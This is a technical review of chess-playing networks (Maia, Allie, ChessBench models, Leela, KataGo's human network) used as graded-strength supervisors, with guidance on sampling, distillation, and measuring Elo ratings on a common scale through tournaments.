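The "1100" in Maia-1100 refers to the rating of the players in its training data, not the network's own playing strength. In the instructions for running Maia, McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg warn that the networks are stronger than the players they learned from, because they make the average move of a player at that rating. A mistake becomes the top move only if players at that rating choose it more often than any other move, so the networks don't reproduce rarer mistakes.

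*ChessArena* (Liu, He and colleagues, 2025) uses Maia-1100 as an opponent for language models and gives its Lichess rating as about 1600, citing the profile of the bot that runs it. That is 500 points above the 1100 in its name. Under the Elo formula, a player rated 500 points above an opponent would expect to score about 95 points in a hundred games.

Zhang and colleagues measured a much smaller excess. They had volunteers on Lichess play the Maia network nearest their own rating, and Maia performed at 1251 against players rated around 1100. The two figures come from different conditions. The public bot uses an opening book and chooses from its own pool of opponents, and Lichess keeps a separate rating for each time control. Maia-1100 is clearly stronger than 1100, but it is unclear whether the excess is 150 points or 500.

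The answer depends partly on how the supervisor picks its move. The simplest rule is to always play the move the network gives the highest probability. The alternative is to sample, choosing each move with the probability the network gives it. In the example with proportions of 50, 30 and 20 per cent, the first rule always plays the first move, while sampling plays all three at the rates people do.

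Sampling from the model's move probabilities matches individual human moves less often than always playing the most likely move. If three moves have probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and these probabilities are right, sampling agrees with a randomly chosen player in 0.5² + 0.3² + 0.2² = 38 per cent of cases, against 50 per cent for the top move. But sampling reproduces the rarer mistakes, which the top-move rule leaves out, so move-matching accuracy is a bad guide to which rule gives the more human supervisor.

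Sampling with a temperature, T, allows a compromise between the two. It raises each probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results to add up to one. At T = 1 the probabilities are unchanged. At T = 0.5 they become roughly 66, 24 and 11 per cent, and as T approaches 0 only the top move remains.

Allie's games with people show how much these choices affect strength. Zhang and colleagues collected 7,483 blitz games against 2,412 Lichess players. They grouped the opponents into 200-point rating bands and calculated each system's performance rating against each band. The skill calibration error is the absolute difference between this rating and the opponents' average rating, so a system evenly matched with every band scores zero.

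| System | Mean error | Largest error | Performance against 1100-rated players | Performance against 2500-rated players |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maia, nearest network | 146 | 336 | 1251 | 2138 |
| Allie, sampling | 127 | 351 | 1134 | 2136 |
| Allie, top move, always set to 2500 | 328 | 677 | 1799 | 2260 |
| Allie, 50 simulations for every move | 80 | 166 | 1180 | 2318 |
| Allie, adaptive search | 49 | 95 | 1196 | 2528 |

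When Allie sampled its moves without search, it came within about 34 points of its target rating against 1100-rated players but was more than 350 points too weak against 2500-rated players. Strong players calculate, and a network without search can imitate the results of their calculation only where it recognises the pattern. Adding search closed this gap when Allie searched more on the moves that people think about longest.

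The version in the top-move row always imitated a 2500-rated player, whoever the opponent was, so its large mean error is weak evidence about the top-move rule. The fair comparison is against 2500-rated opponents, where both search-free versions of Allie aimed at about the same rating. There, choosing the top move gave a rating about 124 points higher than sampling did. The figure of 1799 against the weakest group is a poor estimate of strength, because when a player wins almost every game, the results can't be used to measure how much stronger it is.

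Adaptive search raised Allie's performance against 2500-rated players by nearly 400 points, but its overall move-matching accuracy rose only from 55.7 to 55.9 per cent. Two models can predict human moves almost equally well yet differ greatly in strength, perhaps because a few critical moves decide many games. An experimenter therefore has to measure an imitator's playing strength separately, under the same settings used to produce the labels.

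### Settings for a supervisor

Maia-3 is the best starting point for a supervisor of club strength. On its download page for the older *Maia-2*, CSSLab recommends Maia-3 for new projects. The version with 23 million parameters is half a percentage point less accurate but faster, which helps when labeling millions of positions. The original Maia is still useful for repeating earlier experiments.

The supervisor should normally play without search. Anyone running the original Maia inside Leela's program has to turn search off by limiting it to one node, because search changes how it plays. Liu and colleagues describe Maia-1100 as using tree search, but its developers intended it to run without search. Search does make sense for imitating experts, since Zhang and colleagues found that it improved Allie's predictions for players rated 2300 and above.

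Sampling at temperature 1 is better for experiments about human error. The labels should be drawn once and stored, as with a weakened Stockfish. Always taking the model's top move suits experiments that need a repeatable supervisor, but the result is more like a vote among players of a given rating than the play of any one of them.

Sampling picks each move separately, so in a whole game one move may not fit the plan behind the previous one. One opponent rated 2038 complained that Allie lost a piece through a bad sacrifice that "seemed to come out of nowhere". This inconsistency matters less when labelling isolated positions, though sampling can still occasionally pick a very unlikely move and produce a strange label. Maia-3's engine program has an option that excludes very unlikely moves, but it also removes some real human blunders.

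These models need two ratings, one for the supervisor and one for its imagined opponent. Setting them equal is sensible unless the experiment is about mismatched players. Both are Lichess ratings, blitz for Maia-3 and rapid for Maia-2, so they should not be read as over-the-board ratings or compared directly with Stockfish's UCI_Elo.

Where possible, the supervisor should also receive the moves leading up to the position. Monroe and colleagues compared small versions of Maia-3 and found 55.4 per cent accuracy with seven earlier positions and 54.0 per cent with none. The benefit was greatest at low ratings. Chess puzzles often come without a history. Maia-3 can still handle them because some or all of the history was hidden in 5 per cent of its training cases, and Maia-2 can because it doesn't use history.

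Each of these models also has a second output, trained on the results of human games, that estimates the value of a position. Stockfish's Skill Level setting cannot weaken Stockfish's own values. In one opening position from Zhang and colleagues' test set, Stockfish gave Black a 77 per cent chance of winning, but Black needed to find a series of precise moves. Allie gave White a 78.8 per cent chance, and Black went wrong and lost within five moves. In another position, Allie preferred Black and missed that White could win by sacrificing the queen. People misjudge positions in both ways, although Allie's first estimate may not have been an error.

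However, a value learned from human results can reflect more than the position. In an endgame where White was a queen ahead, Allie gave Black a 75 per cent chance of winning. Zhang and colleagues think the model had picked up signs in the earlier moves that White was running out of time. Ratings affect the prediction too, since a much stronger player often wins from a bad position. An experimenter who wants values for positions alone should set the two ratings equal and consider leaving out the earlier moves.

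### Where the data run thin

According to Maia Chess' *Human-AI Collaboration for Chess*, the current model can target Lichess ratings from 600 to 2600. The older models are more limited. The original Maia covers 1100 to 1900, and Maia-2 groups all ratings below 1100 into one band and all ratings from 2000 up into another, so setting it to 700 or 1000 produces the same player.

Maia-3 accepts ratings below 600, but its training put all such games into a single bin, so the network could not learn much from them about how 300-rated and 500-rated players differ. Also, people who have just learned the rules may not play rated games online, which would leave them out of the training data. A supervisor meant to represent a complete beginner is therefore an extrapolation.

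All games above 2600 share one bin, which has no more weight than a single 100-point band at lower ratings. Carlson tested the effect by feeding Maia-3 three fixed positions and raising both players' ratings to 3200. In a middlegame position, the probability of the top move fell from 0.65 to 0.27, a change too large for the training data to justify. Carlson concludes that the rating input is unreliable above 2600.

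Many of the highest-rated accounts are not ordinary human players. Carlson looked up the accounts in Lichess data and found that bots and accounts flagged for breaking the site's rules, many of them cheaters, supplied 59 to 77 per cent of the unfiltered data at ratings between 2900 and 3000, and 76 to 98 per cent above 3000. A network trained on this unfiltered data would partly imitate engines. The data for club players contained almost no bots.

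Test data are also scarce at the extremes. The shared test set has only 205 positions from games rated above 2850, which gives a margin of error of more than seven percentage points. Monroe and colleagues added about 200,000 positions from very low- and high-rated games before comparing models across the rating range. An overall accuracy such as 57.1 per cent mainly reflects the middle of that range, where most supervisors would be.

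### The same method in Go

Go players have used human-imitating networks for longer. A participant in the forum thread *KataGo v1.15.x* recalls that programs trained on human games reached the fourth or fifth amateur dan, a strong club level, without search. Developers lost interest when engines that learned by playing against themselves became far stronger.

KataGo, a leading open-source Go engine, brought the method back in July 2024. Its *Extra Networks* describes a network trained on many human games to predict the moves of players of all ranks and from different periods. The user can ask for an amateur rank or, unlike with the Maia models, a professional of a given year.

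Carlson measured how often the network's top choice matched the move played. The match rate for amateurs on the KGS server was 52.3 per cent at 5–6 dan and 53.5 per cent at 7 dan and above. For professionals it was 52.1 per cent on games from 2014–15 and 55.5 per cent on games from 2025. These rates are close to those for chess, although a Go player usually has many more legal moves. The weaker ranks would suit a supervisor best, but Carlson's figures cover only strong players, so the network's accuracy at those ranks still has to be tested.

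As in chess, adding search changes how a human-imitating network plays. The release notes for KataGo 1.15.3 include an example configuration that combines the human network with search. This combination keeps some human style, but its play is very strong and possibly slightly superhuman. A weak supervisor should therefore use the human network's own move probabilities, without search.

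## Strong networks that play without search

A policy network trained on human games makes a supervisor of roughly club strength. The same kind of network plays far better, still without looking ahead, if it is trained on an engine's evaluations instead. In this method, called distillation, the engine searches each training position beforehand to label it, and the network learns to predict what such a search would find.

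### From Stockfish's search to training data

The best-known experiment of this kind is Google DeepMind's *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers* (Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues, 2024). The team extracted about 530 million different positions from 10 million Lichess games played in February 2023. They then ran Stockfish 16 for 50 milliseconds on every legal move in every position, which produced 15.3 billion move values and would have taken a single copy of Stockfish 8,864 days. They released the data as ChessBench, along with the trained models.

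They converted each Stockfish score c, in hundredths of a pawn, into a chance of winning:

win% = 100 / (1 + e^(−0.00368208c))

Any forced checkmate counts as 100 per cent. They then divided the range from 0 to 100 into 128 equal bins, each about 0.78 percentage points wide, and trained networks to predict the bin. In the opening trap described earlier, suppose Stockfish scores the exchange on d4 at +40 and the capture on e5 at −150 (both figures are invented). The formula gives 53.7 and 36.5 per cent, which fall in the 69th and 47th bins. The training target also gives some weight to neighbouring bins, so the loss is smaller for a near miss than for a prediction far from the correct bin.

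The three networks are transformers with 9 million, 136 million and 270 million parameters. Each takes the position as a 77-character string that records the pieces, the side to move, castling rights and a few counters. The input doesn't include earlier moves.

### Three training targets

A network can learn from the same games to predict move values, position values or best moves. Each prediction target leads to a different way of choosing moves.

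A network trained on move values takes a position and one legal move, and outputs a probability for each bin. The player runs it on every legal move and calculates an average for each:

Q(s, a) = Σ pᵢzᵢ

Here s is the position, a is the move, pᵢ is the probability of bin i, and zᵢ is the chance of winning that the bin represents. The player chooses the move with the highest average chance of winning. The three main ChessBench models work this way.

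A network trained on position values takes only a position as input. The player tries each legal move on a copy of the board and uses the network to evaluate the resulting position. The value is for the side to move, which is now the opponent, so the player chooses the move with the lowest value. With the invented scores above, Black's chances would be 46.3 per cent after the exchange and 63.5 per cent after the capture, so White would exchange.

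A network trained on best moves outputs a probability for each of 1,968 conceivable moves, and the player takes the most probable legal one. This is a policy network like Maia, but it imitates Stockfish. The policy network runs once per turn, whereas the value players need one run for each legal move, or about thirty. Monroe and Chalmers (2024), in *Mastering Chess with a Transformer Model*, describe valuing every legal move as emulating a search of depth 1. "Search-free" is therefore a slightly inaccurate description of value players, though they never examine the opponent's replies.

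### The tournament

Ruoss and colleagues entered their models in a tournament with Stockfish, AlphaZero and Leela. Each pair played 400 games, for a total of 22,000. AlphaZero and Leela each played in three forms: the policy network alone, the value network alone, and both networks with a search of 400 simulations per move. The researchers counted a puzzle as solved only if the player found every move of the solution.

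| Player | Search | Tournament rating | Lichess rating, mostly against bots | Puzzles solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChessBench model, 9 million | no | 2025 ± 18 | 2054 | 88.9% |
| ChessBench model, 136 million | no | 2259 ± 16 | 2156 | 94.5% |
| ChessBench model, 270 million | no | 2299 ± 15 | 2299 | 95.4% |
| GPT-3.5-turbo-instruct | no | – | 1755 | 66.5% |
| AlphaZero, policy network | no | 1777 ± 25 | – | 56.1% |
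| AlphaZero, value network | no | 1992 ± 19 | – | 82.0% |
| AlphaZero, 400 simulations | yes | 2470 ± 16 | – | 95.6% |
| Leela, policy network | no | 2292 ± 16 | 2224 | 88.6% |
| Leela, value network | no | 2418 ± 16 | 2318 | 95.9% |
| Leela, 400 simulations | yes | 2858 ± 20 | 2620 | 99.6% |
| Stockfish 16, 50 ms per legal move | yes | 2711 ± 18 | 2713 | 99.8% |
| Stockfish 16, 1.5 s per position | yes | 2935 ± 23 | 2940 | 100.0% |

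The tournament scale is fixed by setting the largest ChessBench model to 2299, its Lichess rating against bots. (Against people alone it reached 2895, hence its description as grandmaster-level.)

The teacher that labelled the data was Stockfish at 50 milliseconds per legal move. The 270-million-parameter model was rated 412 Elo points below it. By the Elo formula, the teacher should score about 91 points in a hundred games against the model. Ruoss and colleagues don't know whether larger models would close the gap or something else would have to change.

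The teacher was also 224 points weaker than Stockfish in a normal search of the same total length, about 1.5 seconds, because it divided that time equally among all the moves instead of spending more of it on promising ones. ChessBench labels are good for training, but an experimenter who needs gold labels should get them from a longer search.

Comparisons between families of players are less exact, because Leela and AlphaZero saw the earlier moves of each game and learned from games against themselves. Ruoss and colleagues describe the Leela network, T82, as convolutional, but *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (2025) calls a T82 network with the same basic dimensions a transformer. The Leela row is therefore probably not evidence about convolutional networks.

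### What changes the strength

To find out which ingredients mattered, Ruoss and colleagues trained many versions of the 9-million model on one million games and tested them on 1,000 puzzles:

| Ingredient | Settings | Puzzles solved |
|---|---|---|
| Target | move values / position values / best moves | 83.3 / 77.5 / 65.7% |
| Layers, with parameters held equal | 2 / 4 / 8 / 16 / 32 | 54.7 / 40.5 / 79.5 / 81.3 / 79.5% |
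| Number of bins | 16 / 32 / 64 / 128 / 256 | 83.0 / 83.0 / 84.4 / 83.8 / 83.7% |
| Stockfish's time per move | 0.05 / 0.1 / 0.2 / 0.5 s | 84.0 / 85.4 / 84.3 / 83.3% |
| Choice of positions | each equally often / as often as in real games | 83.3 / 49.9% |

With 1,000 puzzles, differences of a point or two are mostly noise, so the number of bins hardly matters. Stockfish's thinking time also hardly matters, at least for a network this small. Giving Stockfish ten times as long per move produced no better student, so an experimenter can't create students of different strengths by changing its thinking time within this range. Network depth matters up to about eight layers. The four-layer network did worse than the two-layer one, which looks like a training run that went wrong.

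The last row shows why it helps to remove duplicate positions from a training dataset. Real games repeat the same opening positions so often that, without this step, a network trains on too few others.

The choice of training target also had a large effect on playing strength. In a small tournament among the three kinds of player, the network trained on move values rated 492 points above the one trained on best moves, and the network trained on position values rated 257 points above it. But one million games contain about thirty times as many legal moves as positions, so the move-value network had about thirty times as many labels. When Ruoss and colleagues gave each network 40 million labels, the lead over the best-move network was 252 points for move values and 264 for position values, so the advantage of move values over position values came from the amount of data.

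The network trained on best moves remained far behind because its labels contain only Stockfish's top choice. They omit how good that move is, how close the second choice came and which moves lose immediately. Ruoss and colleagues suspect that a network trained on Stockfish's full distribution over moves would make up most of the difference.

*Out-of-distribution Tests Reveal Compositionality in Chess Transformers* describes a weak player trained only on best moves. It used the 270-million-parameter design and nearly all the ChessBench positions. In a tournament, it finished between Stockfish's Skill Levels 2 and 3. In separate games on Lichess, mostly against bots, it reached 1493 at blitz and 1550 at the faster bullet time control. Its blitz rating was about 800 points below the original model's against bots. The training target can't account for the whole gap, since the new model also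 processed only a sixteenth as many training examples.

Training on less data also produces a weaker player. Ruoss and colleagues trained models on 10,000, 100,000 and one million games, and puzzle accuracy rose with each increase. On 10,000 games, models with seven million or more parameters overfitted. Once there is enough data, model size gives finer control. The 270-million-parameter model is rated 274 points above the 9-million one but only 40 above the 136-million one.

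Adding search gives the widest range of strength. In the tournament, search raised the rating of Leela's policy network by 566 points and AlphaZero's by 693. *Engineering Efficient Self-Play Chess* (2026) took one network from 1658 without search to 3251 with 100,000 searches per move, on its own rating scale. The last tenfold increase in searches added only 137 points. A much smaller network distilled from that one reached 2697 with 10,000 searches and 2873 with 100,000. An experimenter could make a series of players from these two networks, although only the weakest would play without search.

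### Leela's networks

Leela's developers also distil search, but they use Leela's own search. A Leela network plays games against itself, and at each turn a search guided by the network examines hundreds of continuations. The policy half of the network then learns to predict the share of visits each move received. If the search made 600 visits, with 420 to one move, 120 to another and 60 to a third, the target probabilities are 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1. The value half learns to predict who won the game. *Beyond Search-Imitation* (2026) stresses that this differs from the DeepMind line of work, which copies the values of a classical engine.

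Visit counts keep the information about second and third choices that a best-move label discards. Leela's policy players are much closer in strength to its value players than the best-move network was to the others, which fits the suspicion of Ruoss and colleagues.

The current reference results come from Monroe and colleagues, whose architecture Maia-3 also uses. They trained Leela-CF, a 191-million-parameter network, on a fixed collection of 2024 self-play games in which an earlier Leela network searched 600 positions per move. They then ran a tournament of 200 games per pair, again fixing the rating of the 270-million-parameter ChessBench model at 2299. The last column gives the number of arithmetic operations needed for one move, assuming twenty legal moves.

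| Player | Rating | Puzzles solved | Operations per move |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leela-CF, value | 2466 ± 36 | 97.2% | 152 billion |
| Leela-CF, policy | 2374 ± 37 | 93.5% | 7.6 billion |
| ChessBench model, 270 million | 2299 ± 36 | 94.2% | 427 billion |
| ChessBench model, 136 million | 2257 ± 36 | 92.7% | 215 billion |
| Older Leela network, value | 2168 ± 36 | 92.5% | 249 billion |
| Older Leela network, policy | 2096 ± 40 | 82.1% | 12.5 billion |
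| ChessBench model, 9 million | 2044 ± 42 | 86.2% | 14.2 billion |

Leela-CF's policy player is 75 points stronger than the 270-million model and needs about one fifty-sixth of the computation. Choosing moves by value adds another 92 points but takes twenty times as much computation.

Monroe and colleagues say that Leela-CF surpassed the model that generated its training data. That model used search to choose the training moves, so it played better than it does without search, which makes the result less surprising.

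Leela-CF has the same dimensions as BT4, a public Leela network that several research groups use, so the two are probably about equally strong. Lc0's *Transformer Progress* (2024), a report from the Leela project, gives the policy strength of BT4 and its predecessors relative to T78, the project's best convolutional network:

| Network | Date | Parameters | Policy rating relative to T78 |
|---|---|---|---|
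| T78 | December 2021 | 194.5 million | 0 |
| BT1 | August 2022 | 92 million | +13 |
| BT2 | March 2023 | 82 million | +123 |
| BT3 | October 2023 | 105.5 million | +179 |
| BT4 | February 2024 | 191.3 million | +270 |

Most of the gain came from better design. At each step of a convolutional network, a square exchanges information only with its neighbours, so information about a piece on h8 takes at least seven steps to reach a1. A transformer can connect the two squares directly. The later BT networks also learn which squares are related in the current position, as Maia-3 does. The older network in Monroe and colleagues' tournament matches T78 in size and computation. It finished 278 points below Leela-CF on policy, close to the 270 points that Lc0 measured.

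The gap shrinks once both networks can search. Monroe and colleagues put them into the full Leela engine and played 2,000 games at each of three time limits, and Leela-CF finished 105 to 112 points ahead. Two networks that are 270 points apart without search may therefore be much closer in strength as complete engines.

### Faults that matter in a supervisor

A chess game is drawn if the same position occurs three times. The ChessBench models receive only the current board, so they can repeat a winning position without detecting the repetition. Ruoss and colleagues added a check that sets a move's value to 50 per cent if it would complete a threefold repetition, but the check doesn't cover repetitions that the opponent is about to force. The best-move model in *Out-of-distribution Tests Reveal Compositionality in Chess Transformers* also had no memory of past moves, and drew 35 per cent of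 its blitz games and 41 per cent of its bullet games on Lichess. Leela's networks receive the previous seven positions, with markers for repeated ones. Failing to detect repetitions lowers a supervisor's rating in matches but hardly affects its labels on isolated positions, so the rating can understate the quality of the labels.

**Aimless play in won positions.** The training labels give every forced checkmate a 100 per cent chance of winning, so they don't distinguish a mate in three from a mate in five. In one game against a person rated 2145, the 9-million-parameter model could have forced mate in three, starting with a knight check on h6. It gave a check on d6 instead, which mates in five. On its next turn it may switch to a different winning plan, because it keeps no record of the previous one. Over a long enough game, it can end up drawing or even losing.

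The workaround is to play the move Stockfish rates highest among the model's five best when all five score above 99 per cent and Stockfish confirms this. That is reasonable for a bot on Lichess, but a supervisor built this way uses a full-strength engine to help finish games. For labelling, it is simpler to leave out positions that are already won, or to accept any move that keeps the win.

**Tactical slips.** Without search, accuracy falls as the solution gets longer. *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer* (Lin, Jin and colleagues, 2026) tested BT4's policy network on checkmate puzzles. The network solved 99.6 per cent of mates in one, 97.0 per cent in two, 89.0 per cent in three, 77.6 per cent in four and 70.7 per cent in five. It also won all five of its games against a player rated above 2100.

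In one of the rare failures on mates in one, White could checkmate by taking a pawn on h7 with the queen, but BT4 gave that move a probability of 28.8 per cent and a pawn capture 35.8 per cent. When Lin and colleagues removed White's own pawn on g2, which had nothing to do with the mate, the probability of the mating move rose to 91.7 per cent. They traced the failure to internal features that gave too much weight to defence. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* argues more generally that a Leela network's learned preferences can override its internal look-ahead.

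The ChessBench models also make mistakes. Chess masters who reviewed the 270-million-parameter model's games found that it played aggressively and often sacrificed material, not always soundly. In most of its losses to bots, a single tactical blunder decided the game. In one game, it took a pawn on h3 with its bishop and lost the bishop to a simple pawn advance.

Policy players are more prone to such slips than value players of similar strength. In the 2024 tournament, Leela's policy network and the value-based 270-million-parameter model were level in games, but the policy network failed 11.4 per cent of the puzzles and the value-based model 4.6 per cent. The gap is wider among small networks. Monroe and Chalmers trained a six-million-parameter policy network that was about 100 points stronger than the 9-million-parameter ChessBench model, but it solved 65.3 per cent of the puzzles while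 the ChessBench model solved 85.5 per cent. Lc0 (2024) estimates that choosing moves by value typically adds about 150 rating points on puzzles. Value players probably do better because they evaluate the position after their own move, when the opponent's refutation is one move closer.

**Unfamiliar positions.** In Chess960, where the pieces start in a shuffled order, the 9-million-parameter model's Lichess rating fell from 2054 to 1539. If an experimenter uses unusual starting positions to get fresh test material, the supervisor will be weaker than its ordinary rating implies.

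The networks can also be right where a search engine is wrong. Monroe and Chalmers describe a game between Leela and Stockfish in which Leela was losing but could build a fortress, a defensive set-up that the opponent cannot break. Their largest network gave the only drawing move a probability of 92.8 per cent and rated a draw as the most likely result. After searching 11 billion positions, Stockfish evaluated itself as seven pawns ahead. Its evaluation stayed above three pawns for more than 100 moves, but the game was drawn. A judge that relied on Stockfish would have marked down the network's correct assessment.

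### Where such a network fits

Search-free networks are best suited to being the student. The ChessBench recipe works with labels from any source, so an experimenter can replace Stockfish's values with a weak supervisor's and leave everything else unchanged. The strong ceiling has to be measured separately, because even a student trained on gold labels doesn't reproduce them perfectly. The 9-million-parameter model trained on move values from one million games picked Stockfish's best move in only 63 per cent of test positions. Training need not take much compute, since Monroe and colleagues trained networks of about four million parameters in roughly four days on a single graphics processor.

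These networks can also supervise a full engine. The 270-million-parameter model or BT4 could supervise Leela with search, and either would label quickly. On one of Google's AI chips, the 270-million-parameter model took 57 milliseconds per position and Leela's T82 policy network took 4.3, so a million labels would take about 16 hours with the first model and 72 minutes with T82. A value network also has an advantage over Stockfish at a low Skill Level, because its values and preferences are weak as well as its moves.

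In a graded set of supervisors, strong search-free networks rank above the human-imitating models and below the engines that search. The ChessBench models and Leela-CF already provide levels rated 2044, 2257, 2299, 2374 and 2466 on the same scale, although some adjacent ratings have overlapping margins of error.

Search-free networks are a poor substitute for a club player. Training on too little data or an uninformative target can lower a network's rating to 1500, but nothing in that training would lead it to make the same blunders as people rated 1500.

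## Measuring every player on one rating scale

The supervisors described so far are labeled with ratings, such as Stockfish set to 2000, Maia-1100 and a search-free network rated 2299. The 2000 and the 2299 come from different pools of opponents, and the 1100 refers to the rating of the people in Maia's training data. To measure the difference in strength between two players, an experimenter has to make them play each other, or the same opponents, under the same conditions.

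### What the labels refer to

Chess.com, Lichess and the international chess federation (FIDE) each use a different rating system. Lichess' *Chess rating systems* explains that their ratings would not be comparable even if all three used the same system, because each rates a different pool of players.

The rating scale can change even within one pool of players. FIDE's *Statistical model for chess tournament simulations* (2025) cites an analysis of 53,305 tournaments in which results did not follow FIDE's table of expected scores. FIDE compressed its ratings on 1 March 2024 to correct this. According to the University at Buffalo's course notes on chess statistics, *CSE702 Week 2+*, the change mapped the range from 1000 to 2000 onto the range from 1400 to 2000. A player rated 1500 in February was therefore rated 1700 in March without having improved, and a supervisor matched to 1500-rated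 players in older data corresponds to a rating of about 1700 on the new scale.

The numbers in the Maia bots' names can be far from their Lichess ratings. A list in the 2021 forum thread *Lichess Blitz rating to FIDE rating* gives blitz ratings of 1458, 1654 and 1774 for the Maia-1100, Maia-1500 and Maia-1900 bots. The weakest and strongest are therefore 316 rating points apart, not the 800 their names suggest. At that gap, the stronger bot should score about 86% against the weaker one, rather than the roughly 99% that an 800-point gap would imply.

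A bot's rating also depends on the time control. Three separate snapshots of the Maia-1100 bot's Lichess profile page, *maia1*, show it at 1459 in blitz, 1520 in bullet and 1605 in classical games, respectively. *ChessArena* gives this bot a rating of about 1600, which is close to the classical figure.

### One network, two ratings 596 points apart

The largest ChessBench model, the search-free network with 270 million parameters, reached 2895 on Lichess when it played only people and 2299 when it played almost only bots. If those were two players in one pool, the higher-rated one would expect to score 97 points in a hundred games. Ruoss and colleagues offer three explanations:

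- People tend to resign when they are clearly losing, and bots play on. The model sometimes drifts in won positions, so it has more chances to spoil a win against a bot.
- Most people on Lichess rarely play bots. The two groups are close to being separate pools, and their ratings may not be on the same scale.
- The model makes occasional tactical mistakes, which bots may punish more severely than people do.

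They leave the question open. Chance can't explain the difference between the two ratings, even though the samples were small, at 174 games against people and 228 against bots. If the opponents were evenly matched, each rating has a standard error of roughly 25 points.

The separate pools probably account for much of the gap. In the same forum thread, Amanj Sherwany reports that the engine Zahak had a blitz rating of about 2400 on Lichess, where it played mostly bots, and 3270 on the CCRL list. Sherwany blames the many Stockfish bots on Lichess, which beat the home-made ones and hold their ratings down. Chessiverse, a company that runs chess bots, says people generally put less effort into games against bots, which would raise the rating of a model that plays only people.

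If the two pools merely use different scales, a conversion would fix the problem, but if bots exploit weaknesses that people miss, no single number describes the model because its strength depends on its opponent. Resignation is the easiest explanation to test. A judge engine could end each game once one side is clearly winning, and the experimenter could measure how much the model's results against bots improve.

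Mixing ratings from the two pools can even reverse the order of a weak-strong pair. Leela with 400 simulations per move has a Lichess rating of 2620 against bots, 275 points below the search-free network's 2895 against humans. In Ruoss and colleagues' tournament, where both played the same opponents, Leela finished 559 points ahead.

### Running the tournament

The standard remedy is a round-robin, in which every candidate plays every other. Ruoss and colleagues ran one with eleven players, with 400 games for each of the 55 pairs. Every player should enter with the same settings it will use for labelling, including any sampling temperature.

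Two players without randomness repeat the same game whenever they start from the same position. With 50 openings and both colours, such a pair has only 100 different games. Playing 400 counts each one four times, so the calculated error will be half of what it should be. Ruoss and colleagues took their starting positions from the *Encyclopaedia of Chess Openings*, a standard reference work.

Each pair of players should play every opening twice, with colours swapped. *Bayesian Elo Rating* puts the advantage of moving first at about 33 rating points, but some openings favour one side much more than that. The forum thread *Fixed nodes games and the pentanomial model* puts the standard deviation of this bias at very roughly 70 points. In the same thread, Kai Laskos reports that treating the two games of an opening as one paired result lowered the variance by 12 per cent, which is equivalent to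 playing about 14 per cent more games.

The rating gaps between players also depend on the set of openings. According to Stockfish's documentation, strong engines draw almost every game from balanced positions, so their ratings bunch together, while openings that favour one side spread them out.

Each player also needs a fixed budget per move, preferably measured in nodes if the player searches. Ruoss and colleagues ran Stockfish on different hardware for its Lichess games and for the tournament, so the same 50 milliseconds may have allowed different amounts of search.

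Game results determine only the differences between players' ratings, so someone has to fix one player's rating by hand. That player is the anchor. Other laboratories should be able to reproduce the anchor exactly, so a published network without search is a good choice. Monroe and colleagues reused Ruoss and colleagues' anchor, the 270-million-parameter model at 2299, with largely different opponents. The 136-million-parameter model came out at 2257, compared with 2259 the first time, and the 9-million-parameter model at 2044, compared with 2025. Both differences are well within the margins of error.

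### Fitting all the results at once

Coulom shows that calculating each player's rating from its score and the average rating of its opponents can give very poor results. Suppose A beats B, B draws with C, and C beats D. Elostat, an older program that uses averages, rates B 218 points above C, although the only game between them was a draw.

A joint fit looks for the set of ratings that makes all the observed results together most probable. Coulom's program BayesElo uses this model for a game between White, rated R_W, and Black, rated R_B:

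P(White wins) = 1 / (1 + 10^((R_B − R_W − a + d)/400))

P(Black wins) = 1 / (1 + 10^((R_W − R_B + a + d)/400))

The remaining probability is the probability of a draw. Here a is the advantage of moving first and d sets how common draws are. With a = 33 and d = 97, White would win 41 per cent of games between two equal players, Black would win 32 per cent, and 27 per cent would be drawn.

BayesElo also starts by assuming that ratings are probably close together, so a large gap takes many games to establish. It places the winner 82 points ahead after a single win and 338 points ahead after ten wins out of ten. Elostat gives a gap of 600 points in both cases.

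The main alternative is Ordo, a program that Ballicora (2015) describes in *Ordo* as calculating ratings from all the results at once. By default it sets the pool's average to 2300, but one option fixes a named player at a chosen rating instead. Another option, listed in *Ordo 1.0.9 (new features for testers)*, reports errors relative to the pool's average instead of the anchor. Neither error is quite enough for comparing a weak-strong pair, which requires the error of the difference between the two players' ratings.

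Ordo and BayesElo can give different rating gaps for the same match. In an example from the forum thread *BayesianElo or Ordo*, Ordo rates a player who scores 76 per cent 200 points above the opponent, regardless of how many games were drawn. BayesElo gave a gap of 158 points when 48 per cent of the games were draws. Ordo is probably the better choice for graded supervisors, because its gaps convert back into scores through the ordinary Elo formula, but BayesElo is safer when some pairs have played only a few games. Ruoss and colleagues used BayesElo for their ratings, as did Monroe and colleagues, so expected scores calculated from those ratings are approximate.

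If weak supervisors seldom draw and strong engines draw most of their games, a single value of d suits neither end of the scale. *Rating competitors in games with strength-dependent tie probabilities* (2025) introduces a rating method for correspondence chess in which the chance of a draw depends on the players' strength. Whichever program the experimenter uses, it's worth comparing its predicted score for each pair with the actual score.

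### How many games are enough

Suppose two players meet N times without draws, and the stronger wins each game with probability p. The standard error of the observed score is √(p(1 − p)/N). To turn this into rating points, one needs to know how fast the rating gap D changes with the score. Differentiating D = 400 × log₁₀(p/(1 − p)) gives

dD/dp = 400 / (ln 10 × p(1 − p)) ≈ 174 / (p(1 − p))

Multiplying the two gives the standard error of the gap:

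SE(D) ≈ 174 / √(N × p(1 − p))

For equal players, p and √(p(1 − p)) are both ½, so the formula becomes 347/√N. After 400 games the standard error is about 17 points and the 95 per cent margin is about 34, so two players who finish 30 points apart may well be equally strong. Halving the error takes four times as many games.

Draws reduce the error because a drawn game scores half a point. If a share d of the games between equal players is drawn, the variance of each game's score falls from ¼ to (1 − d)/4, so the standard error becomes 347 × √((1 − d)/N). When half the games are drawn, the standard error over 400 games is 12 points instead of 17. In the thread *19 days from SF 4 release and about ~30 Elo gain!*, the engine developer Larry Kaufman reports a match with 1,847 wins, 1,566 losses and 5,127 draws, and a 95 per cent margin of 4.8 points, close to the 4.7 that the formula gives.

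Lopsided matches increase the error, as the general formula shows for 400 games without draws:

| True gap | Expected score of the stronger player | Standard error of the measured gap |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 17 |
| 200 | 76% | 20 |
| 400 | 91% | 30 |
| 600 | 97% | 50 |
| 800 | 99% | 88 |

When two players are 800 points apart, the weaker one wins about four games in 400, so one win more or less changes the estimate considerably. If it wins none, the formula for D gives no finite value.

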